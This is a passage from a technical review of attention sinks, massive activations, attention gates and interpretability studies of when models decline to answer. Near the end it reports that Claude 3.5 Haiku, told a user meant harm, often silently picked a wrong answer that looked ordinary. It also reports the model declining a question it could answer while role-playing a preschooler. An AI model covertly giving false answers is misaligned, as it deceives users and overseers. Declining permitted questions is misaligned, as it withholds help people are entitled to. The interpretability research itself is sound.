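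A sink at a later full stop or line break is also a poor place to store information about the request before it, even though its vector could hold evidence of harm. Once the token has massive activations, later heads read almost the same vector from it as from the first token. The evidence may still be in the residual stream, but in the example above, heads read it at less than 1% of its usual strength until a step-down block cancels the large values.

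Shi and colleagues argue that such a rigid vector limits attention's ability to adapt to the text. They made it less rigid by masking the channels with the largest RMSNorm scale factors in the input to attention. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, this raised accuracy on five benchmarks by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points, so the rigidity appears to reduce accuracy only slightly.

### Sinks without massive activations

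If massive activations create the address, removing them should remove the sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by training 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one design choice at a time. They used Gu and colleagues' 30% threshold but counted a sink on any token in the first half of the text.

| Normalisation | Largest activation | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
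|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each block (standard) | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| A second RMSNorm after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| The same, with attention inputs normalised only for queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| Dynamic Tanh instead of RMSNorm | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

A second RMSNorm limits how much any block can add to the stream, so no single block can inject a value in the thousands. Dynamic Tanh squashes each entry separately, so one huge entry cannot shrink the others and a massive activation can no longer produce a constant vector. Yet the model with Dynamic Tanh had more sinks than the standard one. It still used the first token as a sink, so it must have made that token's key distinctive in some other way.

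*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the same result with Dynamic Tanh in a one-billion-parameter Llama-style model. The largest activation fell from 1,416 to 47, while attention stayed concentrated, though less strongly.

Sinks and massive activations can also form without the quadratic amplifier. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues replaced every feed-forward block with an extra attention block, 74% of heads had a sink. The largest activation was 637, and it built up over several layers instead of one. Adding a gate that lets each head scale down its own output nearly eliminated both sinks and massive activations. The next section discusses explicit switches of this kind.

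Large activations also seem possible with few sinks. When they trained a model to predict tokens only at positions 1,024 to 4,096, the largest activation rose to 38,470 while the share of heads with a sink fell to 13%. They conclude that sinks mainly help with predictions that depend on nearby text. This fits poorly with the over-mixing account, in which sinks matter most in long contexts. But they measured sinks on 64-token texts, and this model was never trained to predict tokens at those positions, so the drop might be smaller on long texts.

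### Why the values are so large

RMSNorm discards a vector's overall size, so raising an activation from 3,000 to 12,000 changes little for a head. In the same experiments, switching off weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275, while the share of heads with a sink fell from 46% to 34%.

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, look for the reason in training. During training, each token's vector receives a gradient, the signal that determines how the weights change. Many later tokens attend to the sink, so their gradients pile up there. The gradient that passes back through RMSNorm obeys

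$$\lVert g_x\rVert \le \frac{\lVert\gamma\rVert_\infty\,\lVert g_y\rVert}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}$$

where $g_y$ is the gradient at the output of RMSNorm, $g_x$ the gradient at its input, $\gamma$ the learned scale factors and $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ the root-mean-square size of the token's vector. A large vector therefore damps the gradient that reaches it. McClendon and colleagues removed large channels one at a time from a small model, and the product of gradient and vector size stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, close to what an inverse relation predicts. They also varied the strength of weight decay. The peak size of the massive activation fell roughly with its square root, so four times the decay would halve the peak.

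Chance during training determines which channels carry the massive activations. In three runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed, there was no overlap among the three largest channels. In the run that was tracked closely, these channels were settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000. A steering method that adjusts for particular outlier channels would need to find them again for every model.

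### Whether models need them

The zeroing experiment on Llama 2 suggested that massive activations are indispensable. Owen and colleagues repeated it on a wider range of models, again overwriting the values where they first appear. Perplexity on Wikipedia text changed as follows:

| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 |
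| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |

GPT-2, OPT and Phi-2 also barely changed, and OLMo 2 7B had no massive activations to remove. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would break, though they saw a weak tendency for the damage to be worse in models where the values jump up within a few layers and stay level. In models where the values build up step by step, later layers may restore what the experimenter zeroed, as backup heads do after an ablation, so a small effect doesn't show that such a model could run without massive activations.

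Where massive activations peak in recent hybrid models is hard to explain unless they serve softmax attention. These models, which include Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, use ordinary softmax attention in only some layers. The others use linear attention, which compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size summary. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that massive activations peak immediately before each softmax layer. When they trained small models with a single softmax layer and moved it to a different depth, the peak moved with it. In six hybrids, deleting the four largest values at the input to each softmax layer cut average accuracy by 22% to 64% of its normal level.

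Massive activations may serve other purposes too. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found them in image classifiers that have no attention. They propose that large values keep a network's inputs away from the points where its units switch on or off, so that small disturbances change the output less. Zeroing the top four activations in a small GPT cut the share of predictions that survived an attack from 59% to 2%, while zeroing four random ones lowered it only to 57%. But zeroing the top four also cut ordinary accuracy from 63% to 26%, and a badly damaged model would probably be unstable for many reasons.

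Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested whether outliers arise because one residual stream has to serve as both scratchpad and answer. Vemula split the stream into a scratch stream, which layers could write to and erase, and a protected stream, which layers could only add to and from which the model produced its output. A model with 290 million parameters still developed an outlier channel in the protected stream, on average 3.4 times as large at the first token as over all tokens. A penalty meant to discourage writing to the protected stream raised this ratio to 4.7. Vemula concludes that the outliers are functional, because the model developed them even in a stream designed to make them unnecessary.

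The result counts against the scratchpad explanation, but it is weak evidence that models need massive activations. The protected stream receives its content from the scratch stream through a map that starts out as a plain copy, and the outlier was in the same channel of both streams, so the model may have copied it rather than rebuilt it. The split also left softmax attention unchanged, so any need for a sink remained. In the protected stream, the largest channel was only 7 times the size of the median one, compared with 28 times in the standard model. A comparison model with normalised queries and keys reached similar perplexity, although its outlier was smaller at the first token than elsewhere.

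*Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) tested two other ways of combining the outputs of layers, and neither produced notable massive activations. A standard model in the same tests developed them after its seventh layer.

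## Attention heads that switch off, and models given an explicit switch

To test whether heads that attend to a sink do nothing, researchers have removed such heads and checked whether the model gets worse. They have also trained models whose heads have a separate off switch and checked whether sinks still form.

### A head that works on code and idles on prose

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) tested individual heads in Llama 2 7B by setting their outputs to zero. They call a head active at a token if it adds a lot to the residual stream, and dormant if it adds little. Head 25 in layer 16 attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia text but to other tokens on computer code from GitHub. Removing it made the model's predictions much worse on code and hardly changed them on Wikipedia. A head that had failed to learn anything would be dormant on both. Many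 other heads also switch with the text, and Guo and colleagues picked this one because the condition that activates it is easy to describe.

To see why training produces such heads, they trained a one-layer transformer on strings of characters. Most characters depend only on the one before, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. But "t", "e" and the space are triggers, and the character after a trigger is a copy of the character before it. The feed-forward block learned to predict the ordinary characters, and the head learned to copy. At a trigger, the head attended to the preceding character. Everywhere else it attended to the start token, whose value vector was small. Removing the head made predictions after triggers worse than random guessing but left the others unchanged.

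The model had nearly learned both parts of the task within 1,000 steps, but the start token's attention score kept rising and its value kept shrinking long afterwards. Guo and colleagues explain that these two changes reinforce each other. At an ordinary character, the feed-forward block already produces the right answer, so anything the head adds is noise. If the start token's value is small, moving attention to it reduces the noise, so training raises its score. Once the start token gets most of the attention, its value makes up most of what the head adds, so training shrinks that value further.

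The argument also predicts how fast the score grows. Suppose the start token's score is ahead of the others by $\alpha$. The other tokens' share of the attention is then roughly proportional to $e^{-\alpha}$. Because the prediction was already right without the head, the extra loss grows with the square of this noise, as $e^{-2\alpha}$. Training raises $\alpha$ in proportion to the slope of the loss:

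$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \propto e^{-2\alpha} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\log t + \text{constant}$$

The lead never stops growing, but each additional unit multiplies the training time by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The derivation assumes a simplified model in which only the start token's scores and value can change.

Saved checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open language model, fit this account. In layer 24, the sink's lead grew roughly with the logarithm of training time between steps 10,000 and 100,000, while the values of the sink tokens shrank. Guo and colleagues also added 128 random tokens, one at a time, to the end of a short text. The sink tokens' attention scores varied much less than those of other tokens, so the threshold that a sink sets for other tokens is nearly constant.

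Mutual reinforcement depends on softmax. With ReLU attention, the small model learned the task within 200 steps and formed no sink. A three-layer version trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, the usual training algorithm for language models, still formed sinks but had no massive activations.

### Counting the inactive heads

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, removed many heads at once from 14 Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. They scored every head on each prompt and set the outputs of those that looked inactive to zero, so the set of removed heads could change from prompt to prompt. They then measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

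They compared twelve ways to score a head: six basic scores, and a version of each that divides the head's score by the average for its layer. Two of the basic scores use the attention weights, measuring either the average attention to the first token or how few tokens the attention falls on. Two use the length of the value vectors, either the first token's or the average. The other two use the length of the head's output, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens. The table gives the largest share of heads they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

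| Model | Heads chosen by attention to the first token | Heads chosen by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

Average output length, relative to the layer, was the best score in 8 of the 14 models and among the top three in 13. The right-hand column uses whichever score worked best in each model, so it somewhat overstates what you would find using any single score.

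Using first-token attention to identify inactive heads can miss some and wrongly include others. A head's output is a weighted average of values, so it is also small when the head spreads its attention over several tokens with small values. Such a head is inactive even though it has no sink on the first token. A head that gives the first token 80% of its attention may still get something useful from the other 20%. Output length captures both cases because it measures what the head produces. In Llama 3.1 8B, for any score not based on first-token attention, fewer than 19% of the heads it picked were also among those with the most first-token attention.

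In OLMo 2, for example, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to set the threshold for first-token attention at 7.7% to select 15% of the heads on MMLU, so most heads barely attend to the first token on these prompts. Selecting the same share on another benchmark required a threshold of 26.5%. The threshold for relative output length stayed between 0.43 and 0.48 on all three benchmarks they tried.

The 12% average is lower than the 99% of heads in Llama-3-8B in which Gu and colleagues found a sink, because the two figures measure different things. A head like the one for apostrophes in Gemma has a strong sink, but removing it from a whole prompt would do harm. The 12% is therefore closer to the share of heads that contribute almost nothing anywhere in a prompt than to the share that are idle at a typical token.

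The exact percentage is also unstable. Between the base and chat versions, it fell from 17.1% to 11.0% in Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 8.3% to 19.5% in OLMo 2 7B. The score distributions hardly changed with chat training, so small differences seem to shift the cutoff a lot. A head that a model can spare on multiple-choice questions might also still be needed to recognise a harmful request.

### Three ways to build an off switch

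If heads use the sink to switch themselves off, a model with a simpler way to do so should not need one. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between zero and one that the head computes from the current token:

$$o_i' = \sigma(x_i \cdot w)\, o_i, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the current token's vector after normalisation, and $w$ is the gate's learned weight vector. When $x_i \cdot w$ is −5, the gate is 0.7% open, and the head adds almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to.

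Qiu, Wang and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, compared more than 30 variants, mainly in a 15-billion-parameter model. Gating the head's output worked best. One gate per head cut perplexity from 6.03 to 5.79 and added only 1.6 million parameters, while a separate gate for each entry of the output cut it to 5.76. Gating the keys instead barely helped, reducing perplexity only to 6.02. In another comparison, output gates reduced the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%.

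In an ordinary head, the value and output matrices act one after the other and amount to a single linear map. A gate between them makes the map nonlinear. Qiu, Wang and colleagues attribute part of the improvement in perplexity to this nonlinearity, so the improvement alone is not evidence about sinks.

The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released with open weights in 2025, have a learned sink parameter instead. As Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, describe it, each head has one extra learned number $b$ in the softmax denominator:

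$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_l e^{s_{il}}}$$

The extra term takes a share of the attention but has no value vector, so that share adds exactly zero. Setting $b = 0$ gives the variant that adds 1 to the denominator. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites Evan Miller's 2023 essay on that variant, "Attention Is Off By One".

A third approach changes softmax so that all the attention weights can be zero or close to it. Examples are Bondarenko and colleagues' clipped softmax, Gu and colleagues' sigmoid, and the rectified softmax in *Softpick* (2025).

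### Which gates replace the sink

A gate could make sinks disappear for reasons unrelated to switching heads off, for example because any extra scaling makes training easier. To test this, Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied what the gate depends on in their 7-billion-parameter models:

| What sets the gate | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
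| The token's current vector, one gate per channel | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
| The token's current vector, one gate per head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| The token's current vector, one gate for all heads | 31.2% | 316 | 10.2 |
| Nothing: a fixed learned number per head | 41.3% | 1,884 | 10.1 |
| The token's position | 41.1% | 1,755 | 10.1 |
| The token's word embedding | 31.1% | 1,966 | 10.0 |

A fixed gate can make a head permanently quieter, but it can't switch the head off at one token and on at the next. Sinks remained almost unchanged with this gate, so heads evidently use them for something that varies with the text. A gate set by the word embedding depends on which word the token is but not on its context. That would be enough for a head like the one in BERT that has nothing to do at words that aren't nouns, which may be why this gate removed some sinks but not most. A single gate for all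 heads can't silence one head while others stay active, and many sinks remained with this gate too. Sinks nearly vanished only when each head, or each channel, had a gate that depended on the token's current vector. This is strong evidence that a sink acts as a learned gate, which the model builds from softmax because it has no explicit gate.

In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models with gates still need massive activations. They trained models with two billion parameters and capped every value in the residual stream. Without gates, training broke down when the cap was 100 or lower. With gates, a cap of 10 raised the final loss by only 0.003. The gated model still produced massive activations when its values were uncapped, even though it barely needed them. The largest was about 2,800, compared with 6,000 without gates.

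Fesser and colleagues distinguished two kinds of sink in image models and found that gates replace only one of them. With gates, sinks with near-zero values fell from 0.25 per image to none, while broadcast sinks, which add the same sizeable vector to many tokens, rose from 0.09 to 3.80. If language models behave similarly, a sink that remains in a gated model may be doing something other than keeping a head idle.

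### Heads as experts

The similarity between sinks and gates can also be derived from the softmax formula. In a head with a learned sink, the share of attention that goes to real tokens is

$$1 - A_{i,\text{sink}} = \frac{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}{e^{b} + \sum_l e^{s_{il}}} = \sigma(L_i - b), \qquad L_i = \log \sum_l e^{s_{il}}$$

Fu and colleagues point out that this is a sigmoid gate on the head's output. An ordinary sink works the same way when its value is near zero, except that the first token's score replaces $b$ and $L_i$ covers only the other tokens. Guo and colleagues measured nearly constant sink scores, which makes the match closer because $b$ is a constant.

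The implicit gate depends on the attention scores, so it opens when the head finds a matching token. An explicit gate depends only on the current token's vector, so it can stay shut even when there is a strong match. The implicit gate also opens as the text gets longer, because $L_i$ sums over more tokens.

Fu and colleagues compare an attention layer to a mixture of experts, in which a router picks a few of many feed-forward blocks for each token. The heads correspond to the experts and the gates to the router. The analogy is loose because the model still computes every head in full, whereas a mixture of experts saves computation by skipping the experts the router doesn't pick.

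Routers tend to keep picking the same few experts, so the rest learn little. Fu and colleagues looked for a similar imbalance among attention heads by averaging each head's gate over many tokens, and found it in Llama 3.1 8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-Next. In smaller models they trained, the imbalance appeared earliest with explicit gates, later with learned sinks and last with ordinary attention. This order makes sense if an ordinary head must shrink the first token's value before it has a working gate.

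They then added a training penalty for uneven use of heads. In models with 0.6 to 2 billion parameters, average accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points, so some of the unused capacity was useful. But a head with a low average isn't necessarily wasted, since the apostrophe head would also have a low average.

Without the penalty, the same heads were active on every dataset Fu and colleagues tried, which seems to conflict with the Llama 2 head that is active on code and inactive on prose. Both findings can hold if most heads have a stable average level of activity and a smaller number switch on or off depending on the subject. Fu and colleagues' measure also counts only attention to the sink, so it has the same limitation as the first-token score.

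### Sinks that survive beside a switch

Several recent open-weight models have one of these switches. Fu and colleagues list gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4 as having learned sinks, and Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 as having gates. Llama 3 and Qwen3 have neither, nor do most open models that researchers have studied in detail.

Models with learned sinks can still give the first token substantial attention, as Fu and colleagues report for DeepSeek-V4. The developer MiniMax tried learned sinks and left them out of its final design. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the learned sink took most of the spare attention in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others, and that predictions did not consistently improve.

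Studies disagree about whether gpt-oss has attention sinks on real tokens. Qiu, Huang and colleagues report that these sinks and massive activations have both disappeared. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-20b has sinks on the first token, mainly in the middle layers. Averaging may explain part of the difference. Qiu, Huang and colleagues averaged their attention maps over all layers, and gpt-oss alternates between layers that can attend to the whole text and layers limited to nearby tokens. Sinks confined to some layers would look weak in such an average.

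*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* also suggests a reason for sinks to persist. A learned sink has no value vector, so it can only remove output. To add the same constant vector at many tokens, a head has to get it from a real token, and the first token is a convenient source. Gu and colleagues' small models had no such need, since an extra key with a value of zero completely took over as the sink. The score of their extra key could also change with the query, whereas the gpt-oss sink's score, $b$, is the same at every token.

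Qiu, Huang and colleagues found weaker attention sinks in Qwen3-Next, which has explicit gates, than in the other models they examined, and no value in its residual stream above 38.5. One channel was still unusually large at nearly every token, and gpt-oss has channels like this too. They call these channels residual sinks and argue that the sinks help the model rescale its other channels through RMSNorm. Fu and colleagues warn that implicit gates could still form beside explicit ones if some tokens still absorb spare attention. Two gates would then control the same head, and reading only the explicit one would overstate how active the head is.

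Sinks can also become rarer for reasons other than these switches. Google's Gemma 4 has only seven or eight layers that attend to the whole text. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that the model attends to its text sink only in those layers. The sink gets 10% to 22% of the attention from question tokens, a sixth to a third of what sinks get in the other models tested.

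The experiments on gates measured perplexity, benchmark accuracy and sinks, so they don't show whether steering works differently in a gated model. It might, because the gate is computed directly from the residual stream. A steering vector that raises $x_i \cdot w$ from −5 to 0 would open the gate from 0.7% to 50%. In a model without gates, the same vector could activate the head only by changing its queries and keys enough for some token to score higher than the sink. Results from steering Qwen3 may therefore not carry over to Qwen3.5.

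## Declining as the default: Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku

An attention head is idle when the text contains nothing for it to retrieve. A whole model can be in a similar position, such as when a user asks where a nonexistent basketball player was born. The model can decline to answer or invent a birthplace, and in some chat models the choice depends on features that indicate whether a name is familiar.

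### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for such features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They then had the base model, the version before chat training, complete sentences about them, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

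They then recorded which sparse-autoencoder features were active at the last token of each name, and scored every feature by

$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

where $f^{\text{unknown}}$ is the share of unknown entities on which the feature is active, and $f^{\text{known}}$ the share of known ones. A feature that is active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known names scores 0.75. Swapping the two terms gives the score for known-entity features. To find features that work for any kind of name, they ranked each one by its lowest score across the four types of entity. The scores rose through the early layers and levelled off around layer 9 of the 26 in Gemma 2 2B.

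The best known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and the best unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-entity features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

Ferrando and colleagues next steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google had trained to decline some questions it couldn't answer. They call this knowledge refusal, to distinguish it from refusal on safety grounds. The unsteered model declined some of 100 questions about unknown entities. When they added the unknown-entity feature at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn, the model declined almost all of them. The steered model also declined to say where LeBron James was born, which the unsteered model answered correctly.

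Steering with the known-entity feature could make the model answer a question it would otherwise decline. When asked when Wilson Brown, a non-existent player, was born, the model declined without steering but gave the date August 1, 1994 with it. On average, though, this feature made declining only slightly less common, and in Llama 3.1 8B it made no difference.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, so these features existed before Google trained Gemma 2 to decline anything. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training linked the existing features to declining.

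The steering was very strong, though, with an added vector about twice as long as the residual stream. If the two are at right angles, RMSNorm shrinks the original content to about 45% of its usual strength in the next block's input. A vector that large could disrupt a model in many ways, so Ferrando and colleagues also steered with ten random features for comparison. Stronger steering also didn't always make the model more likely to decline. Asked about the little-known player Leo Barnhorst, the model invented a birthplace without steering, declined at strengths of 200 and 300, and called him a professional soccer player at 500.

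### Which way Gemma 2's default runs

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) takes these results to mean that Gemma 2 declines by default and answers only when a known-entity feature suppresses that default, the opposite of what it finds in Qwen3-1.7B. The experiments on Gemma 2 don't settle this. Ferrando and colleagues also edited the chat model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, and the model then declined far less often, which looks more like a model that answers unless something marks the name as unfamiliar. When they asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones.

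Declining could still be the default if the unknown-entity feature is active for any name until a known-entity feature switches it off. One could test this by suppressing the known-entity feature for a famous name and seeing whether the model declines. Ferrando and colleagues only strengthened the known-entity feature in Gemma 2, but researchers at Anthropic have run a test of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

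### The "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features to imitate what the model's feed-forward blocks compute. For each prompt, they replaced the feed-forward blocks with these features, kept the attention weights from the original run, and calculated how strongly each active feature affected each later one. They drew the results as a diagram called an attribution graph. Because the graph describes this modified model, they checked it by changing the same features in the original Haiku.

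Their main example is an unknown name, Michael Batkin. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Haiku continued with pickleball. Asked in a chat which sport he plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. The graph for the apology shows three influences:

1. Features that are active in any chat-formatted prompt switch on a group of "can't answer" features.
2. The tokens of the name, together with a general feature for first names, switch on "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
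3. Features for sport push the model to name one, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them.

If the question is about Michael Jordan, his name activates features for known entities and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model outputs "Basketball".

When Lindsey and colleagues boosted the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. They also suppressed these features in the question about Jordan, a test missing for Gemma 2, and Haiku sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". These replies fit a default of declining, although they are less clear than an outright "I don't know".

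Other results fit this account less well. Boosting the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity to have much effect. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the circuit as "on" by default for any question. The published examples are all questions about named people. The wider claim is based on the finding that the "can't answer" features receive direct input from features for the chat format, which is present in every conversation. This finding also suggests that the default depends on the chat format as much as on the network, since the same network guessed "pickleball" without that format.

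### When recognising a name isn't enough

The circuit can fail when the model recognizes a name but can't recall the fact in question. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it declined. Several known-entity and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the known-entity and known-answer features strongly enough, Haiku declined the Karpathy question too. They suggest that the circuit may only estimate, from the names in a question, whether the model is likely to be able to answer it.

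In four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, familiarity with a name also doesn't guarantee accurate answers about it. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked the models about 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. A simple classifier could use the models' activations to distinguish famous from invented names almost perfectly, even in the smallest model. Yet under a strict grader, the largest model answered correctly all five times for only 19 of the 42 famous athletes, and the smallest did so for none. Distinguishing correct from false answers about famous athletes was much harder than distinguishing famous from invented names.

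These models also almost never declined. Brzezinka counted two refusals and one hedged reply in 2,520 answers, a third of which were about people who don't exist. A model can therefore contain a clear familiarity signal that has almost no influence on whether it answers. In Gemma 2 and Haiku, chat training seems to have connected the signal to whether the model answers.

Besides the familiarity features, there may be a feature closer to doubt about the answer itself. In Gemma 2B, an earlier Google model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. Given one of each, it would be more active before the wrong answer about 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. On ordinary text, it responds to phrases such as "for reasons unknown".

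Role-play can produce the opposite failure, in which the model declines despite having the answer. The August 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal notes on early results, reports a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When told it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27, the model said it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. It gave the correct answer, $3\sqrt{3}$, when it was given no role or was told it was a graduate student. In the attribution graph, features for preschool children activated features for role-playing a child, which strengthened the "I don't know" features.

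A feature for hard problems also fed this pathway. It was active for the graduate student too, so it wasn't enough on its own to make the model decline. It was inactive for the square root of 25, which the "preschooler" answered, and boosting it there made declining more likely. The "I don't know" features seem to add up several kinds of evidence, including some unrelated to what the model can recall. This comes from one graph of one prompt, and Anthropic asks readers to treat such notes like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

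### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model computes. The Batkin and Karpathy examples therefore show that Haiku can work this way, but not how often it does.

Other groups have since built the same tools for open models. In a 2025 joint review by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that these tools reproduced many of the original findings. Their examples include recalling a fact in two steps and finding the opposite of a word, but not the "can't answer" circuit. They also note that each graph covers a single prompt, and that the transcoder often misses too much of the computation for it to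 be traced.

The most serious gap in the link between declining and idle heads is that the graphs take the attention weights as given. They can show what a head carried from one token to another, but not why it attended there or whether it would otherwise have attended to something else.

### Heads that stop fetching facts

Ferrando and colleagues measured attention directly. They patched activations from prompts about known entities into prompts about unknown ones to find the route a fact takes through Gemma 2. Early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads at the end of the sentence attend to that token and copy facts from it. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, head 5 in layer 18 extracts "Clippers" and "Raptors" from the name of the basketball player Kawhi Leonard.

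These fact-fetching heads attended much more to known names than to unknown ones. To test whether the entity features cause this difference, Ferrando and colleagues added them at the last token of the name, where they can change that token's key. The unknown-entity feature lowered attention to known names, and the known-entity feature raised attention to unknown ones. They compared each feature with ten random ones, at roughly a fifth of the strength they had used to make Gemma decline. The table gives the number of comparisons in which the entity feature had a significantly larger average effect across all the later heads.

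| Model | Known-entity feature raised attention more | Unknown-entity feature lowered attention more |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The weak result for Gemma 2 9B may be due more to the choice of feature than to the model, since the model's second-ranked unknown-entity feature passed 9 of the 10 comparisons.

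The attention that a name loses goes to other tokens. Suppose a head reads from 100 tokens, of which the first scores 8, the name scores 12 and the rest score zero. The name gets 98% of the attention. If the unknown-entity feature lowers the name's score to 6, its share drops to 12% and the first token's rises to 86%. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head is now almost inactive. This would directly link the two senses of doing nothing, because an unfamiliar name would make the fact-fetching heads attend mostly to the sink. Ferrando and colleagues measured only the attention to the name, so it is a guess that the rest goes to the first token, though a plausible one because Barbero and colleagues found strong sinks on the start token in the related Gemma 7B.

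It is also unclear whether the loss of attention makes the model decline. Ferrando and colleagues measured attention when the model was given sentences to complete, but measured declining when the chat model was asked questions. The unknown-entity feature could make the chat model decline through a different mechanism, as in Haiku, where "unknown name" features act on "can't answer" features. In a base model, if a head retrieved no information, the later layers would still predict an answer without it.

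### A refusal feature that redirects attention

Anthropic has tested more directly whether attention carries the effect, in a case that involves harm rather than missing knowledge. The method comes from Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. If the vectors of the reading token and of the token it might read are each a sum of features, the attention score splits into one term for each pair of features:

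$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\,\big(f_i^\top W f_j\big) + \text{remainder}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ at the reading token, $b_j$ is the activity of feature $j$ at the other token, and $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the features' directions. The matrix $W$ combines the head's query and key weights. The remainder covers constant terms and anything the features don't capture. A positive term increases attention to the other token, and a negative term decreases it.

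Kamath and colleagues applied this to a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. A "correct answer" feature was active at the option 1945. It formed a positive pair with a feature at the end of the prompt for "a multiple-choice answer is due", so certain heads attended to that option and carried its letter forward. When the researchers suppressed the "correct answer" feature at 1945 and added it to a wrong option, the model's answer changed.

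In the November 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, researchers used these heads to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku withholds information. They wrote 129 two-option questions and paired each with a statement suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm. Haiku often chose the wrong option in response. Users can't see this kind of withholding because the reply looks like an ordinary answer.

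| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No harmful statement | 100% |
| Harmful statement | 48.1% |
| Harmful statement, "refuse-and-redirect" feature suppressed | 93% |
| Harmful statement, "harm detection" feature boosted on the wrong option | 81% |

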